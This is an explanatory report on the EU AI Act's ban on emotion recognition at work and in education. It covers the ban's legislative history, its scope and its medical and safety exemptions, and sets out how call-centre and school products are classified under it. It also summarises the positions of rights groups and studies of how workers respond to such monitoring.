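# Lessons from banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools

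## The EU ban and how it came about

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer what a person feels from signals such as the face, the voice or the heartbeat. The European Union has banned it in workplaces and education institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Emotion recognition in these settings is one of the few uses of AI that the Act forbids outright.

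Emotion inference means concluding what a person feels from data about them. It is part of a wider practice, mental-state inference, which also covers people's intentions, beliefs, illnesses and personalities. An AI assistant that adapts its answers to a user's mood does some of this too, usually from text, so the ban matters well beyond call centres and classrooms.

### What the tools take in and put out

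A call centre is a typical setting. The software measures the pitch, loudness and speed of the agent's voice on each call, and the length of pauses. A statistical model converts those measurements into a score, such as how calm or irritated the agent sounds. The score goes to a supervisor's dashboard or to the agent as a prompt during the call. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a legal commentary on the ban, lists Cogito, HireVue, Cognisess and Emotiv among the companies that have built products to read employees' emotional and mental states, or that at least "claim to be able to" do so.

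Budapest Bank in Hungary used voice analysis of this kind on staff and customers. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had breached several principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority reasoned that employees needed a separate weighing of interests because of their subordinate position. The case appears in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

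Systems used in schools work the same way but analyse images instead of sound, taken from a classroom camera or from the pupil's own webcam during a video lesson. The software locates each face, measures the direction of the head and eyes and the position of the mouth and brows, and labels the pupil as, for example, attentive, bored or confused. The teacher gets an engagement rating for each pupil or for the whole class. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, counts education among the fields where emotion recognition is already in use. Some systems combine emotion recognition with another function. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a system that monitors students during a test and also identifies their emotions.

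Other products measure brain activity through headbands inside hard hats, or heart rate and skin response through earbuds and chest straps. In every case the software measures the body and then infers a state that no sensor measures directly. The legal definitions in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, follow those two steps. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. An emotion recognition system is an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from such data.

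### Where the ban sits in the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk. The highest tier consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine of them on its *AI Act* page, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition at work and in education.

High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal, but the companies behind them must meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. This tier includes software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores applicants for credit. Systems in the tier below have only transparency duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at artificial content. Most AI systems fall into the lowest tier, which carries almost no duties.

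The same product can fall into different tiers depending on whose voice it analyses. An employer that uses the call-centre software on its agents breaks the ban. If the employer uses it on callers instead, the software counts as high-risk under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 50 also requires the employer to inform callers about it. A CV sorter that infers no emotions is also high-risk, because it is used in hiring decisions.

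The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the call-centre example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer, as is a school that buys engagement software. The Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, reprinted in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

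The ban forbids anyone to market, put into service or use AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is meant "for medical or safety reasons". The provision does not contain the words "biometric data", but the Commission's Guidelines of 4 February 2025 on the prohibited practices interpret it as covering only systems that use such data. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Guidelines as non-binding.

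### Two separate reasons

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which lawmakers give their reasons. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's website, explains this ban with an argument about science and an argument about power.

The scientific argument starts from "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may do so differently from one day to the next. Lawmakers list three shortcomings:

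- *Limited reliability*: people in the same emotional state do not consistently show the same signs.
- *Lack of specificity*: a sign such as a scowl accompanies several states, of which anger is only one.
- *Limited generalisability*: a link that holds in one group or setting may fail in another.

Such errors need not fall evenly on everyone, and the lawmakers expected discriminatory outcomes from them.

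The argument about power would apply even if the systems made no errors. An employer decides on pay, shifts and dismissal, and a school decides on marks and admission, so workers and pupils cannot easily refuse a camera or dispute the software's results. Lawmakers concluded that this imbalance, together with the intrusiveness of the systems, could lead to worse treatment of particular people or whole groups.

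Better technology would weaken only the scientific argument. If software could detect irritation in a voice with perfect accuracy, the concern about false readings would disappear, but the concern about power would remain. It might well grow, since a supervisor who knows for certain which agents resent the new rota can do more with that knowledge than one with an unreliable guess. In practice the two concerns compound each other, because a false reading does the most damage to someone who cannot contest it.

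The ban's scope suggests that the imbalance of power mattered more to lawmakers than doubts about the science. Those doubts apply to a customer in a shop as much as to the cashier, yet the ban protects only the cashier. The Future of Privacy Forum also treats the imbalance of power as the main reason. Roberto Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that lawmakers voiced serious doubts about the technology but prohibited it only in narrow cases, which he calls a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle. The medical exception also suggests that power mattered more, since a method too unreliable for appraising staff does not become reliable in a clinic, although medical devices do have to pass their own checks. If power was the deciding reason, more accurate tools would not by themselves justify lifting the ban.

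### From proposal to law

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 did not ban emotion recognition in workplaces or schools. According to Wolters Kluwer, the proposal classed emotion recognition as high-risk only when police or migration, asylum or border authorities used it.

Data protection authorities objected within two months. On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion in which they called the use of AI to infer people's emotions "highly undesirable". They wanted lawmakers to prohibit it except for well-specified uses in health or research. Civil society groups also campaigned for a general prohibition, and European Digital Rights, a network of such groups, published a joint statement that November. The opinion had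 some influence. The Hungarian authority cited it against Budapest Bank, and its phrase "infer emotions of a natural person" also appears in Article 5(1)(f).

The European Parliament took up the demand in part. On 14 June 2023 it adopted amendments that added a ban to Article 5 covering law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions. In *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law firm Bird & Bird links the scientific doubts in Recital 44 to Amendment 52, one of the amendments adopted that day.

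Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Those governments run the police forces and border services that Parliament's version would have bound. The deal reached in December 2023 kept the ban for workplaces and education institutions but removed it for law enforcement and border management.

iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project, had already developed software for border use that was meant to detect deception in travellers' faces. Rights groups and some lawmakers had fought for years to learn more about it, and in September 2023 the EU's Court of Justice denied access to project documents on grounds of commercial interest. The trade publication Biometric Update covered the case in February 2024, after the deal, in *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

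Police and border uses of emotion recognition stayed in the high-risk tier, where the Commission's 2021 proposal had put them. Somewhat oddly, the strictest rule now covers workplaces and schools, where the proposal had not singled out emotion recognition.

Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, in a resolution attached to the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

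### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

When the Act entered into force, some parts of it did not yet apply. The dates below come from the current version of the timetable, in *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban and the other original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties, apart from fines on providers of general-purpose models |
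| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including market surveillance and the Article 50 duties to inform |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including emotion recognition outside work and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |

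Published accounts disagree about when the ban became enforceable. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives 2 August 2025 in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, while the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. Both dates are correct, but for different chapters of the Act. The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025. Article 113 sets no early date for the chapter on market surveillance and enforcement, so that chapter did not apply until the general date of 2 August 2026. For a year, the Act provided for fines, but its rules for the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that investigate breaches, did not yet apply.

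The EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus adds prohibitions to Article 5 but leaves point (f) unchanged. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most of those present saw no need to revise the list of prohibitions, largely because enforcement had not begun and they had little experience to judge by. The prohibitions are also harder to change than the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, because any change to Article 5 takes a full legislative amendment, whereas the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses by delegated act, which is quicker.

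The Omnibus did postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III uses were moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. As the National Law Review points out, the delay also covers AI in employment and education that is high-risk but not prohibited.

The delay widens the gap between the settings where emotion recognition is banned and all others. Until December 2027, a shop can run emotion recognition software on its customers' faces without the risk management and human oversight that the Act will later require, although it must already tell them about it and comply with the GDPR. A system that reaches the market before that date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider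 and deployer must comply by August 2030. The ban does not exempt existing systems, so an employer that installed voice-scoring software for its agents years before the Act has had to comply since February 2025.

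## What the ban covers and what it exempts

Four conditions must hold at once before the ban applies. The European Commission sets them out in its Guidelines on prohibited practices:

1. A provider or deployer places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an education institution.
4. It has no medical or safety purpose.

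A system that fails any of these conditions is not banned, though other duties often apply to it. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as inferring an emotion, because the Act does not define emotions and the bodily signs of anger, tiredness and concentration overlap. The Guidelines fill many gaps with examples, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Selling, supplying and using

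A company places a system on the market when it first offers it in the EU in the course of business. This applies whatever the price or form, so free downloads, cloud access and software built into a headset all count. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it to a deployer for first use or starts using its own. A bank can therefore break the ban by using voice-scoring software it wrote itself, even if it never sells it.

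"Use" covers the whole life of a system, including misuse that the supplier could not have foreseen. Suppose a vendor sells software for analysing callers, and its contract forbids buyers to use it on their staff. An employer that does so anyway breaks the ban, and the contract is no defence. The deployer is the company, not the supervisor who reads the dashboard, even if a contractor runs the software for the company.

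The vendor's position is less certain. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, the ban may cover a product on the market if the technology "is capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, that would include any general-purpose model that can process a recorded voice. Elsewhere the Commission more cautiously bases each party's responsibility on its control over the system and on who is best placed to prevent the prohibited use. On that basis, a vendor can argue that its product is lawful if it analyses only callers, but not if it shows supervisors their agents' moods.

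### What counts as an emotion

Article 5(1)(f) mentions only inferring emotions, but the Commission applies the ban to identifying them too, partly because Recital 44 mentions both. In the Commission's terms, software identifies anger when it compares a voice with a stored pattern that a programmer has marked as anger. It infers anger when it learns from many examples how angry people tend to sound and applies that to a new voice. A ban on inferring alone would leave the cruder pattern-matching software legal.

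Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, contempt and amusement. The list is open-ended, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret "emotion" broadly. Vendors can't avoid the ban by renaming an emotion, since software that detects an "angry attitude" in someone's voice falls under the ban just as software that detects anger does.

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition. A camera that sounds an alarm when a lorry driver's eyelids droop therefore does not count, and neither does software that detects whether someone is ill. Wolters Kluwer cites a headband that uses workers' brain waves to detect fatigue and brief lapses into sleep, and warns the wearer immediately. The EU's workplace safety agency published a case study of it in 2024.

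Stress is harder to classify because it raises the heart rate and is also something a person feels. Respondents to the Dutch data protection authority's consultation on the ban said that stress, pain and fatigue could each be both an emotion and a physical state. The Act does not settle whether stress counts as an emotion, but the Commission indirectly treats it as one. It discusses stress monitoring under the medical and safety exemptions and says it does not qualify, which would be unnecessary if stress were a physical state, since the ban would not cover it.

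Attention is also hard to classify. Recital 18 does not list it as an emotion, but the Guidelines treat software that infers students' interest and attention as banned. By contrast, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system that detects when a driver loses focus is not emotion recognition, because losing focus means drowsiness, falling asleep or sudden illness. Both systems may measure the person's gaze and eyelids, but the one in the car is used to detect that someone is falling asleep, and the one in the classroom to infer that someone is not interested.

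Software may detect visible expressions such as smiles but may not interpret them as emotions. The Guidelines give the example of a broadcaster that lawfully counts how often its presenters smile at the camera. Software that concludes from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is unhappy counts as emotion recognition. The same distinction applies to raised voices, whispers and gestures.

This distinction is clear but easy to exploit. A shop could buy software that only counts its cashiers' smiles, and let managers infer who is unhappy. Wolters Kluwer warns that vendors may use this as an "escape" route, a risk that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had raised with the Dutch authority. Recital 18 offers some protection because it withdraws the exclusion when expressions "are used for identifying or inferring emotions", without specifying that the software must draw the inference.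 A regulator could argue that the exclusion therefore doesn't cover a smile count that managers use only to judge morale.

The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave out intentions, such as when software detects from an employee's face in meetings that the employee intends to resign. The Commission includes intentions in the ban, with little explanation. The Dutch authority also includes them, and Wolters Kluwer defends this wide interpretation because it suits the ban's purpose.

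The question makes little difference for much software, because a system that predicts resignations by detecting boredom or discontent already infers emotions. It matters for a model trained to predict resignations directly from faces, which may never produce an emotion label. Because the ban carries heavy fines, a court might hesitate to read into it a word that lawmakers left out.

Psychologists usually distinguish an emotion, a short reaction to something in particular, from a mood, which lasts longer and need not be about anything. The Act doesn't make this distinction, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers mood detection. The 2026 draft suggests that it does, because its examples of emotion recognition include a smartwatch "mood monitor" that reports whether the wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored.

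### Biometric data and written text

The Commission limits the ban to biometric data, so the ban does not cover inferring emotions from what people write. The Commission argues that the ban should have a similar scope to the list of high-risk uses and the duty to inform people, which both apply to "emotion recognition systems", a term that by definition requires biometric data. But lawmakers did not use this defined term in the ban, so they may have wanted it to cover more. It is unclear which argument the Court of Justice would accept.

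On the Commission's interpretation, the ban covers software that infers frustration from an employee's typing rhythm in a chat message, which is biometric data, but not software that infers it from the words of the same message. The Guidelines give a harmless example of this exclusion, a system that analyses the tone of an article. But their summary of what is out of scope covers any inference of emotions without biometric data, which would include a system that scores the emotion in the text of every message an employee sends. The 2026 draft adds stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, to the methods that do not use biometric data.

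Recorded speech is a harder case. A program can transcribe a call and then analyse only the words, without the pitch, loudness or pace of the voice. By the Commission's reasoning, this is probably text analysis, even though the employer recorded the agent's voice to produce the transcript.

Lawyers also disagree about what biometric data are. The GDPR's definition covers only data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, as a fingerprint does. The AI Act's definition omits those words. A rough heart-rate reading from a wristband could belong to thousands of people, so it is probably not biometric data under the GDPR, but it can be under the AI Act.

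Under Recital 14 of the AI Act, "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, which limits the term to data that can identify someone. The Act's own definition omits that requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission appears to have disregarded the recital when it addressed this mismatch in a footnote to the Guidelines. If the GDPR's definition governed the ban, tools that read emotions but cannot identify anyone would be legal at work. In the 2026 draft, the Commission says the omission is deliberate because the Act is meant to cover biometric data whether or not a system uses them to identify someone.

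The Commission's argument is stronger. A recital can help interpret a definition, but it cannot restore words that lawmakers removed from it. The GDPR's test also doesn't suit the purpose of the ban, because an employer that hands out wristbands can identify the wearers without using their heartbeat data.

The mismatch still matters for data protection, because Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that serve to identify people, and data about emotions may not qualify. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority did not explicitly classify the voice data as biometric under Article 9. It treated them as ordinary personal data but examined the bank's practice more strictly because of the risks of AI. The same voice recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act and ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

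### Where work and education begin and end

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include offices, factories, shops, stadiums, cars and virtual spaces such as video calls, and the Dutch authority adds the homes of people who work remotely. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. It also protects job applicants, because the imbalance of power exists before anyone signs a contract. An employer may not use emotion recognition in a job interview or during a probationary period.

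The ban applies even when a product's purpose is benevolent. Some products analyse voices and faces in hybrid video meetings to show a team its emotional tone, usually to raise social awareness and prevent conflict. Under the Guidelines, the ban covers these products.

Education institutions include public and private schools of every level, vocational schools and continuing training, online or in person, and can typically issue a certificate. The ban also applies to admission tests. It covers a language app that reads its users' emotions if a school requires students to use it, but not if people choose it for themselves. Exam software may follow students' eyes to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it falls under the ban if it also looks for signs of anxiety.

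The Guidelines allow some training uses of emotion recognition that have no obvious basis in the Act. A call centre may use it to train its agents, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect appraisals, promotions or anything else in the employment relationship. The Guidelines also allow it in role-play for trainee actors and teachers, as long as it cannot influence their marks. These exceptions make sense if the ban is mainly about power, since superiors gain little power from a score they cannot act on. But Article 5(1)(f) exempts only uses for medical or safety reasons, so an employer that relies on the training exception risks having a court reject it.

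### Bystanders and side features

Tools for watching customers can easily capture staff too. A supermarket may use cameras to spot a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, but its cashiers appear in the same picture. The Commission's examples are not quite consistent about such cases. It requires that the supermarket's system track no employees. But it accepts that software that looks for aggressive behaviour in a football stadium will unavoidably make some inferences about security staff, and it leaves that software outside the ban because assessing employees is not the primary objective. The deployer must still try to avoid screening staff and must ensure that they suffer no disadvantage. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the Guidelines' treatment of this problem superficial.

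The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber. The Commission's example of exam software suggests that it does, because that software is mainly meant to catch cheating and detecting anxiety is an additional function. If the ban depended only on a system's main purpose, vendors could evade it by building emotion recognition into almost any other product.

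The stadium and exam cases are consistent if the test is whether anyone wants the emotional reading. The stadium system detects a guard's anger by accident, and nobody there wants that information. An exam system reports anxiety because someone built that function and someone else switched it on. However, the Guidelines do not state such a test, and until a regulator or court adopts one, vendors of products with a mood feature cannot be sure whether the ban covers them.

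### The medical and safety exemptions

The Commission interprets both exemptions narrowly. It takes therapeutic use to cover only medical devices with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. An app that promises to improve employees' mood is not a medical device just because its vendor calls it therapeutic.

The Guidelines also accept tools that assist employees or students with autism, or that improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. For instance, a student with autism might use software that explains classmates' expressions. This use doesn't fit the medical exemption neatly, because the software reads the emotions of the classmates, who are not patients, and helps with communication rather than treating an illness. The Guidelines do not make clear whether such an aid needs the CE mark.

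An employer can invoke safety only to protect life and health, not to prevent theft or fraud. It must show that emotion recognition is strictly necessary for that purpose and that no less intrusive method would work. It must also limit how long, how widely and on whom it uses the system. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion as one safeguard. The employer may not use data collected for safety for any other purpose. Where EU employment law requires it, the employer must consult workers or their representatives before introducing the technology.

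An employer may not measure employees' anxiety or boredom in general, but it may do so where stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger, for example among people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals. Wolters Kluwer mentions construction and transport as likely sectors. Even then, the employer may not use the readings to judge anyone's performance.

Neither exemption covers monitoring for stress, burnout or depression, or systems that assess well-being, motivation or job satisfaction. Wolters Kluwer expects this to stop some products for corporate wellness programmes, where the goals of improving well-being and tracking productivity are closely linked. The Commission says that continuous monitoring through wearables may itself increase stress at work. Member states may protect workers more strictly than the EU does, for example by forbidding emotion recognition at work even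 for medical purposes.

### A duty to prevent stress without measuring it

The ban stops employers from monitoring stress through workers' bodily signals, but the European Parliament also wants employers to do more to prevent stress. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), 29% of EU workers reported in 2025 that their job had caused or worsened stress, depression or anxiety. Psychosocial risks are features of work that can harm mental health, such as an excessive workload, little autonomy or harassment. EU law already requires employers to prevent all risks at work, but it covers psychosocial risks only indirectly.

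In October 2026 Parliament voted 413 to 210 to call on the Commission to propose EU rules with stronger duties for employers. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) reports that the final text was more moderate than the committee's version. It asked for an impact assessment before any proposal and dropped a legal presumption that damage to workers' health is work-related. Employers' organisations had opposed new legislation, arguing that better enforcement of existing law would do more than new reporting duties. The Commission has three months to answer. It is also drafting a Quality Jobs Act, due by the end of 2026, that could address the issue.

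Such a duty mostly does not conflict with the ban, even though an employer would have to act on stress that it is not allowed to measure. Psychosocial risks arise from the way an employer organises work, which the employer can examine directly. Williams Jimenez wants employers to work with workers' representatives to assess workload, working time, autonomy and role clarity, none of which requires a heart-rate sensor. Because these methods are available, it is also harder to claim that biometric monitoring is necessary, as the safety exemption requires.

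A new duty could still have the side effect of encouraging employers to analyze what their employees write, because they may want a cheap way to produce evidence of their efforts. The ban does not cover software that estimates stress from emails and chat messages, although employees might find it as intrusive as a wristband.

### Duties outside the ban

Systems that qualify for the medical or safety exemption are high-risk, as is emotion recognition outside work and education, and both will face the duties for that tier from December 2027. The category is wide. In the 2026 draft, it includes cameras that gauge the mood of a concert audience, software that measures players' excitement to improve a video game, and the smartwatch mood monitor, even if only the wearer sees the results. AI companions that communicate in text are not specifically high-risk, but those that read emotions from voice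 or video calls may be.

Article 6(3) allows providers to exempt some systems on the high-risk list by their own assessment. They cannot exempt systems that profile people, meaning systems that automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Scoring a caller's anger looks like profiling, so few vendors of emotion recognition could use the exemption. Those that try must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine providers they find to have misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

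Employers that rely on the medical or safety exemption must still inform employees about the system under Article 50(3), which already applies. A system that uses customers' emotions against them may also break the Act's separate prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

Fewer rules apply to systems that infer emotions from text, because they do not meet the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with AI, but Article 50(3) does not require that they also be told the chatbot is estimating their mood.

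At work, however, text analysis can be high-risk under Annex III's separate employment heading, which covers systems that help to select applicants or evaluate workers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the key issue is whether a system materially influences employment decisions. If the software's output heavily influences how the employer evaluates workers, a manager's signature on the final decision does not change the classification.

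### One call-centre product in six variants

The ban can cover one use of a call-centre product and not another, depending on which signal the product analyses, whose signal it is and what the product infers from it. The results below assume that the Commission's interpretation is correct.

| Variant | Does the ban apply? | Main reason | Other duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the agent's voice for anger | Yes | It infers a worker's emotion from biometric data | None that would make it lawful |
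| Scores the customer's voice for anger | No | The customer is not at work or in education | High-risk rules from December 2027; duty to inform callers now |
| Scores the agent's chat text for frustration | No | Written words are not biometric data | High-risk rules from December 2027 if it influences the agent's evaluation |
| Detects the agent's fatigue | No | Fatigue is a physical state | Possibly the high-risk rules on employment |
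| Shows agents' stress levels, from voice or wristbands, on a dashboard | Yes | Stress counts as an emotion, and well-being is not an exempt purpose | None that would make it lawful |
| Transcribes meetings and reports the participants' mood | Probably, if it uses voices or faces | The mood feature infers emotions, though it is secondary | None for a mood feature that falls under the ban |

The ban most clearly covers emotion recognition applied to an agent's voice. The employer may use it only for training, and only if no score reaches anyone who decides on the agent's pay or promotion.

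A call centre that analyses the emotions in customers' voices must keep the agent's side of the conversation out of the analysis. If managers rate agents by how angry their callers sound, the ban still does not apply, because the software infers nothing about the agents' emotions. But the scores are then used to evaluate workers, which can also bring the system under the high-risk rules on employment.

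The chat variant is lawful only as long as it analyzes only the words. A later update that adds typing rhythm to improve accuracy would bring it under the ban. The employer would have to notice the change in the vendor's release notes, because the dashboard score might look the same.

Fatigue detection is lawful here because Recital 18 excludes physical states in general, so the variant does not need the safety exemption. The recital's examples are pilots and drivers, whose tiredness can kill people, but the exclusion also covers call-centre agents, whose tiredness endangers nobody. However, if the product labels a slow and quiet voice "disengaged" instead of "tired", it is reporting an attitude rather than a physical state, and the ban applies.

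A vendor is unlikely to avoid the ban by making the stress dashboard show only team averages, because the software must still assess each agent's emotions to calculate an average. The Commission applied the same reasoning to the concert audience, where the system screens individuals to assess the crowd's mood. A system that measured only the general noise level in the room would be different because it would not infer any particular person's emotions.

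The meeting transcriber is the least clear of the six cases. Transcription alone is outside the ban, and a mood feature that uses only the words in the transcript probably is too. If the feature also analyses tone of voice or faces, the example of the exam software suggests that the ban applies, even though most buyers want the product for its transcripts. An employer can avoid the question by switching the feature off, but it is harder to avoid for a vendor that keeps selling the feature to employers in the EU.

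## Three views on regulating emotion inference

The ban prohibits one kind of inference in two settings, and people disagree about whether it is too narrow, too broad or aimed at the wrong thing. Digital rights groups want it to cover every setting and more kinds of data. Vendors and employers want to be allowed to use tools that have been shown to work, on people who agree to their use. Several privacy scholars would regulate how organisations use inferences and who may have them, rather than the act of inferring.

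### The inference itself as the wrong

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the Dutch data protection authority in December 2024 that the law should ban emotion recognition in all contexts. For workplaces and schools, it recommended no exceptions, even for medicine. European Digital Rights, Access Now, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19 and others had made a similar demand in April 2023, while the Act was still a draft. They asked the European Parliament to ban the inference of "emotions and mental states" from any physical, physiological or behavioural data, biometric or not (ARTICLE 19, 2023).

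The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2021), had taken almost the same position in their joint opinion. They wanted few exceptions, and these did not include safety, which employers can now invoke.

The central argument is that people should control who knows what they feel. They normally decide which feelings to show and to whom, and a manager who wants to know more has to ask. Software that infers feelings from a face or voice takes that decision away from them. Marda and Jakubowska, who wrote for ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights before the Act was adopted, see this as an attack on human dignity, because the software sorts people into arbitrary categories about the most intimate parts of their lives. EPIC gives the example of a company in China that combined emotion recognition with school marks to classify pupils. It labelled pupils who listened attentively but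 got bad marks the "falsely earnest type".

Such a verdict is also very hard to contest. An employee accused of arriving late can produce a timesheet, but nobody can prove that they did not feel resentful. Marda and Jakubowska conclude that whoever runs the system declares the truth about a person, which worsens an existing imbalance of power.

Rights groups also object to how emotion recognition changes people's behaviour. Sociologists use the term emotional labour for displaying or suppressing feelings as part of a job, such as a flight attendant smiling at a rude passenger. EPIC expects emotion scoring to add to this labour, since employees must work out which expressions the system rewards and then keep producing them. It also expects people to hold back opinions, and cites a Center for Democracy and Technology report on surveillance in American schools, in which 58% of students said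 that monitoring kept them from sharing their honest thoughts. That report covered school monitoring in general, so it is only indirect evidence about emotion recognition.

Consent does not solve the problem for these groups, at least where one side has power over the other. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed. A pupil cannot opt out of a camera that films the whole class, and can rarely change schools to avoid it. Employees may agree because they need the job, and EPIC points out that many do not know about the software.

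Rights groups say both that the technology cannot read emotions and that it exposes people's inner lives. These claims are compatible because accurate and inaccurate scores do different kinds of harm. An accurate score reveals a feeling that the employee wanted to keep private. If the scores are close to random, a supervisor learns little from them, but they can still attribute feelings to employees who never had them. Both kinds of score put pressure on people to perform for the software. EPIC accordingly says that the harm to privacy and autonomy exists whether or not a product works, and Marda and Jakubowska reject training the systems to be more accurate.

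EPIC responds to the argument that emotion recognition could save lives by saying that less intrusive methods are available. A haulage company can limit driving hours, require breaks and install sensors that detect when a lorry swerves. Access Now's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), the group's advice to the Commission on the ban, asks for a safety exemption that covers only fatigue detection. The Act does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban does not cover fatigue detection even without an exemption. Access Now particularly wanted the exemption to exclude "aggression detection", which it considers the most dangerous form of emotion recognition. In January 2025, Biometric Update reported that rights groups expected companies to pass off emotion recognition products as health and safety tools.

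Rights groups have the stronger case on police and border uses. Access Now calls it "incomprehensible" that a ban justified by imbalances of power leaves these uses out, and a traveller facing a border guard is in a weaker position than a cashier facing a shop manager. While the Act was a draft, Access Now also warned that a definition limited to biometric data would create loopholes. The exclusion of written text is now one of them.

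A ban in every setting is harder to justify. It would cover a device that an autistic adult buys for help with conversations at home, where no employer or school is involved. The people the owner talks to may not have agreed to its use, but the owner has freely agreed to it.

### What workers say

Claims about pressure and lost privacy are partly about how workers react, which researchers can study. Nazanin Andalibi, Kat Roemmich and their colleagues at the University of Michigan have done much of this research.

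For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew their employer used software to infer their feelings or other inner states. The other nine imagined that a monitoring tool they already had at work, such as a security camera, could also do this. The interviewers avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless the participant used them first, and left questions about privacy until the end.

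One customer service agent said that if the software rated her as not perky enough on a call, it sent her an encouraging prompt to smile more. Participants accepted that employers care about professional behaviour, but did not accept employers checking the feelings behind it. A social worker did not mind staff surveys about her mood, because she could choose what to answer. A teacher did not want her employer to know even that she was happy in her job, so her objection did not come from having something to hide.

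Roemmich and colleagues found that workers perform emotions both to satisfy their employer and to keep their real feelings to themselves. Software that purportedly detects those feelings threatens workers' ability to hide them, an interest the researchers call emotional privacy. They doubt that technical fixes or policies can remove many of the harms, and would prefer employers not to adopt the technology. The study used fifteen interviews, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. Most of the participants who knew they were being analysed worked with the public, in jobs where employers have long expected a cheerful manner.

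In the group's larger survey, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers recruited the other 106 from among people of colour, gender minorities and people with experience of mental illness. Participants first rated 28 scenarios in which an employer inferred their emotions, either from what they said and wrote or from images of their faces. The scenarios covered 14 purposes, such as diagnosing mental illness early. Participants then described, in their own words, any benefits and risks they saw.

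About 32% saw no benefit to themselves, although the scenarios had suggested many. Another 15.9% mentioned early detection of health problems, and one man thought anything that diagnosed cognitive decline sooner would help everyone. But those who saw benefits also listed risks, including misdiagnosis, discrimination and job loss. Some expected to fake emotions or quit. In an article for the University of Michigan School of Information, Andalibi quotes a participant with several health conditions who said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

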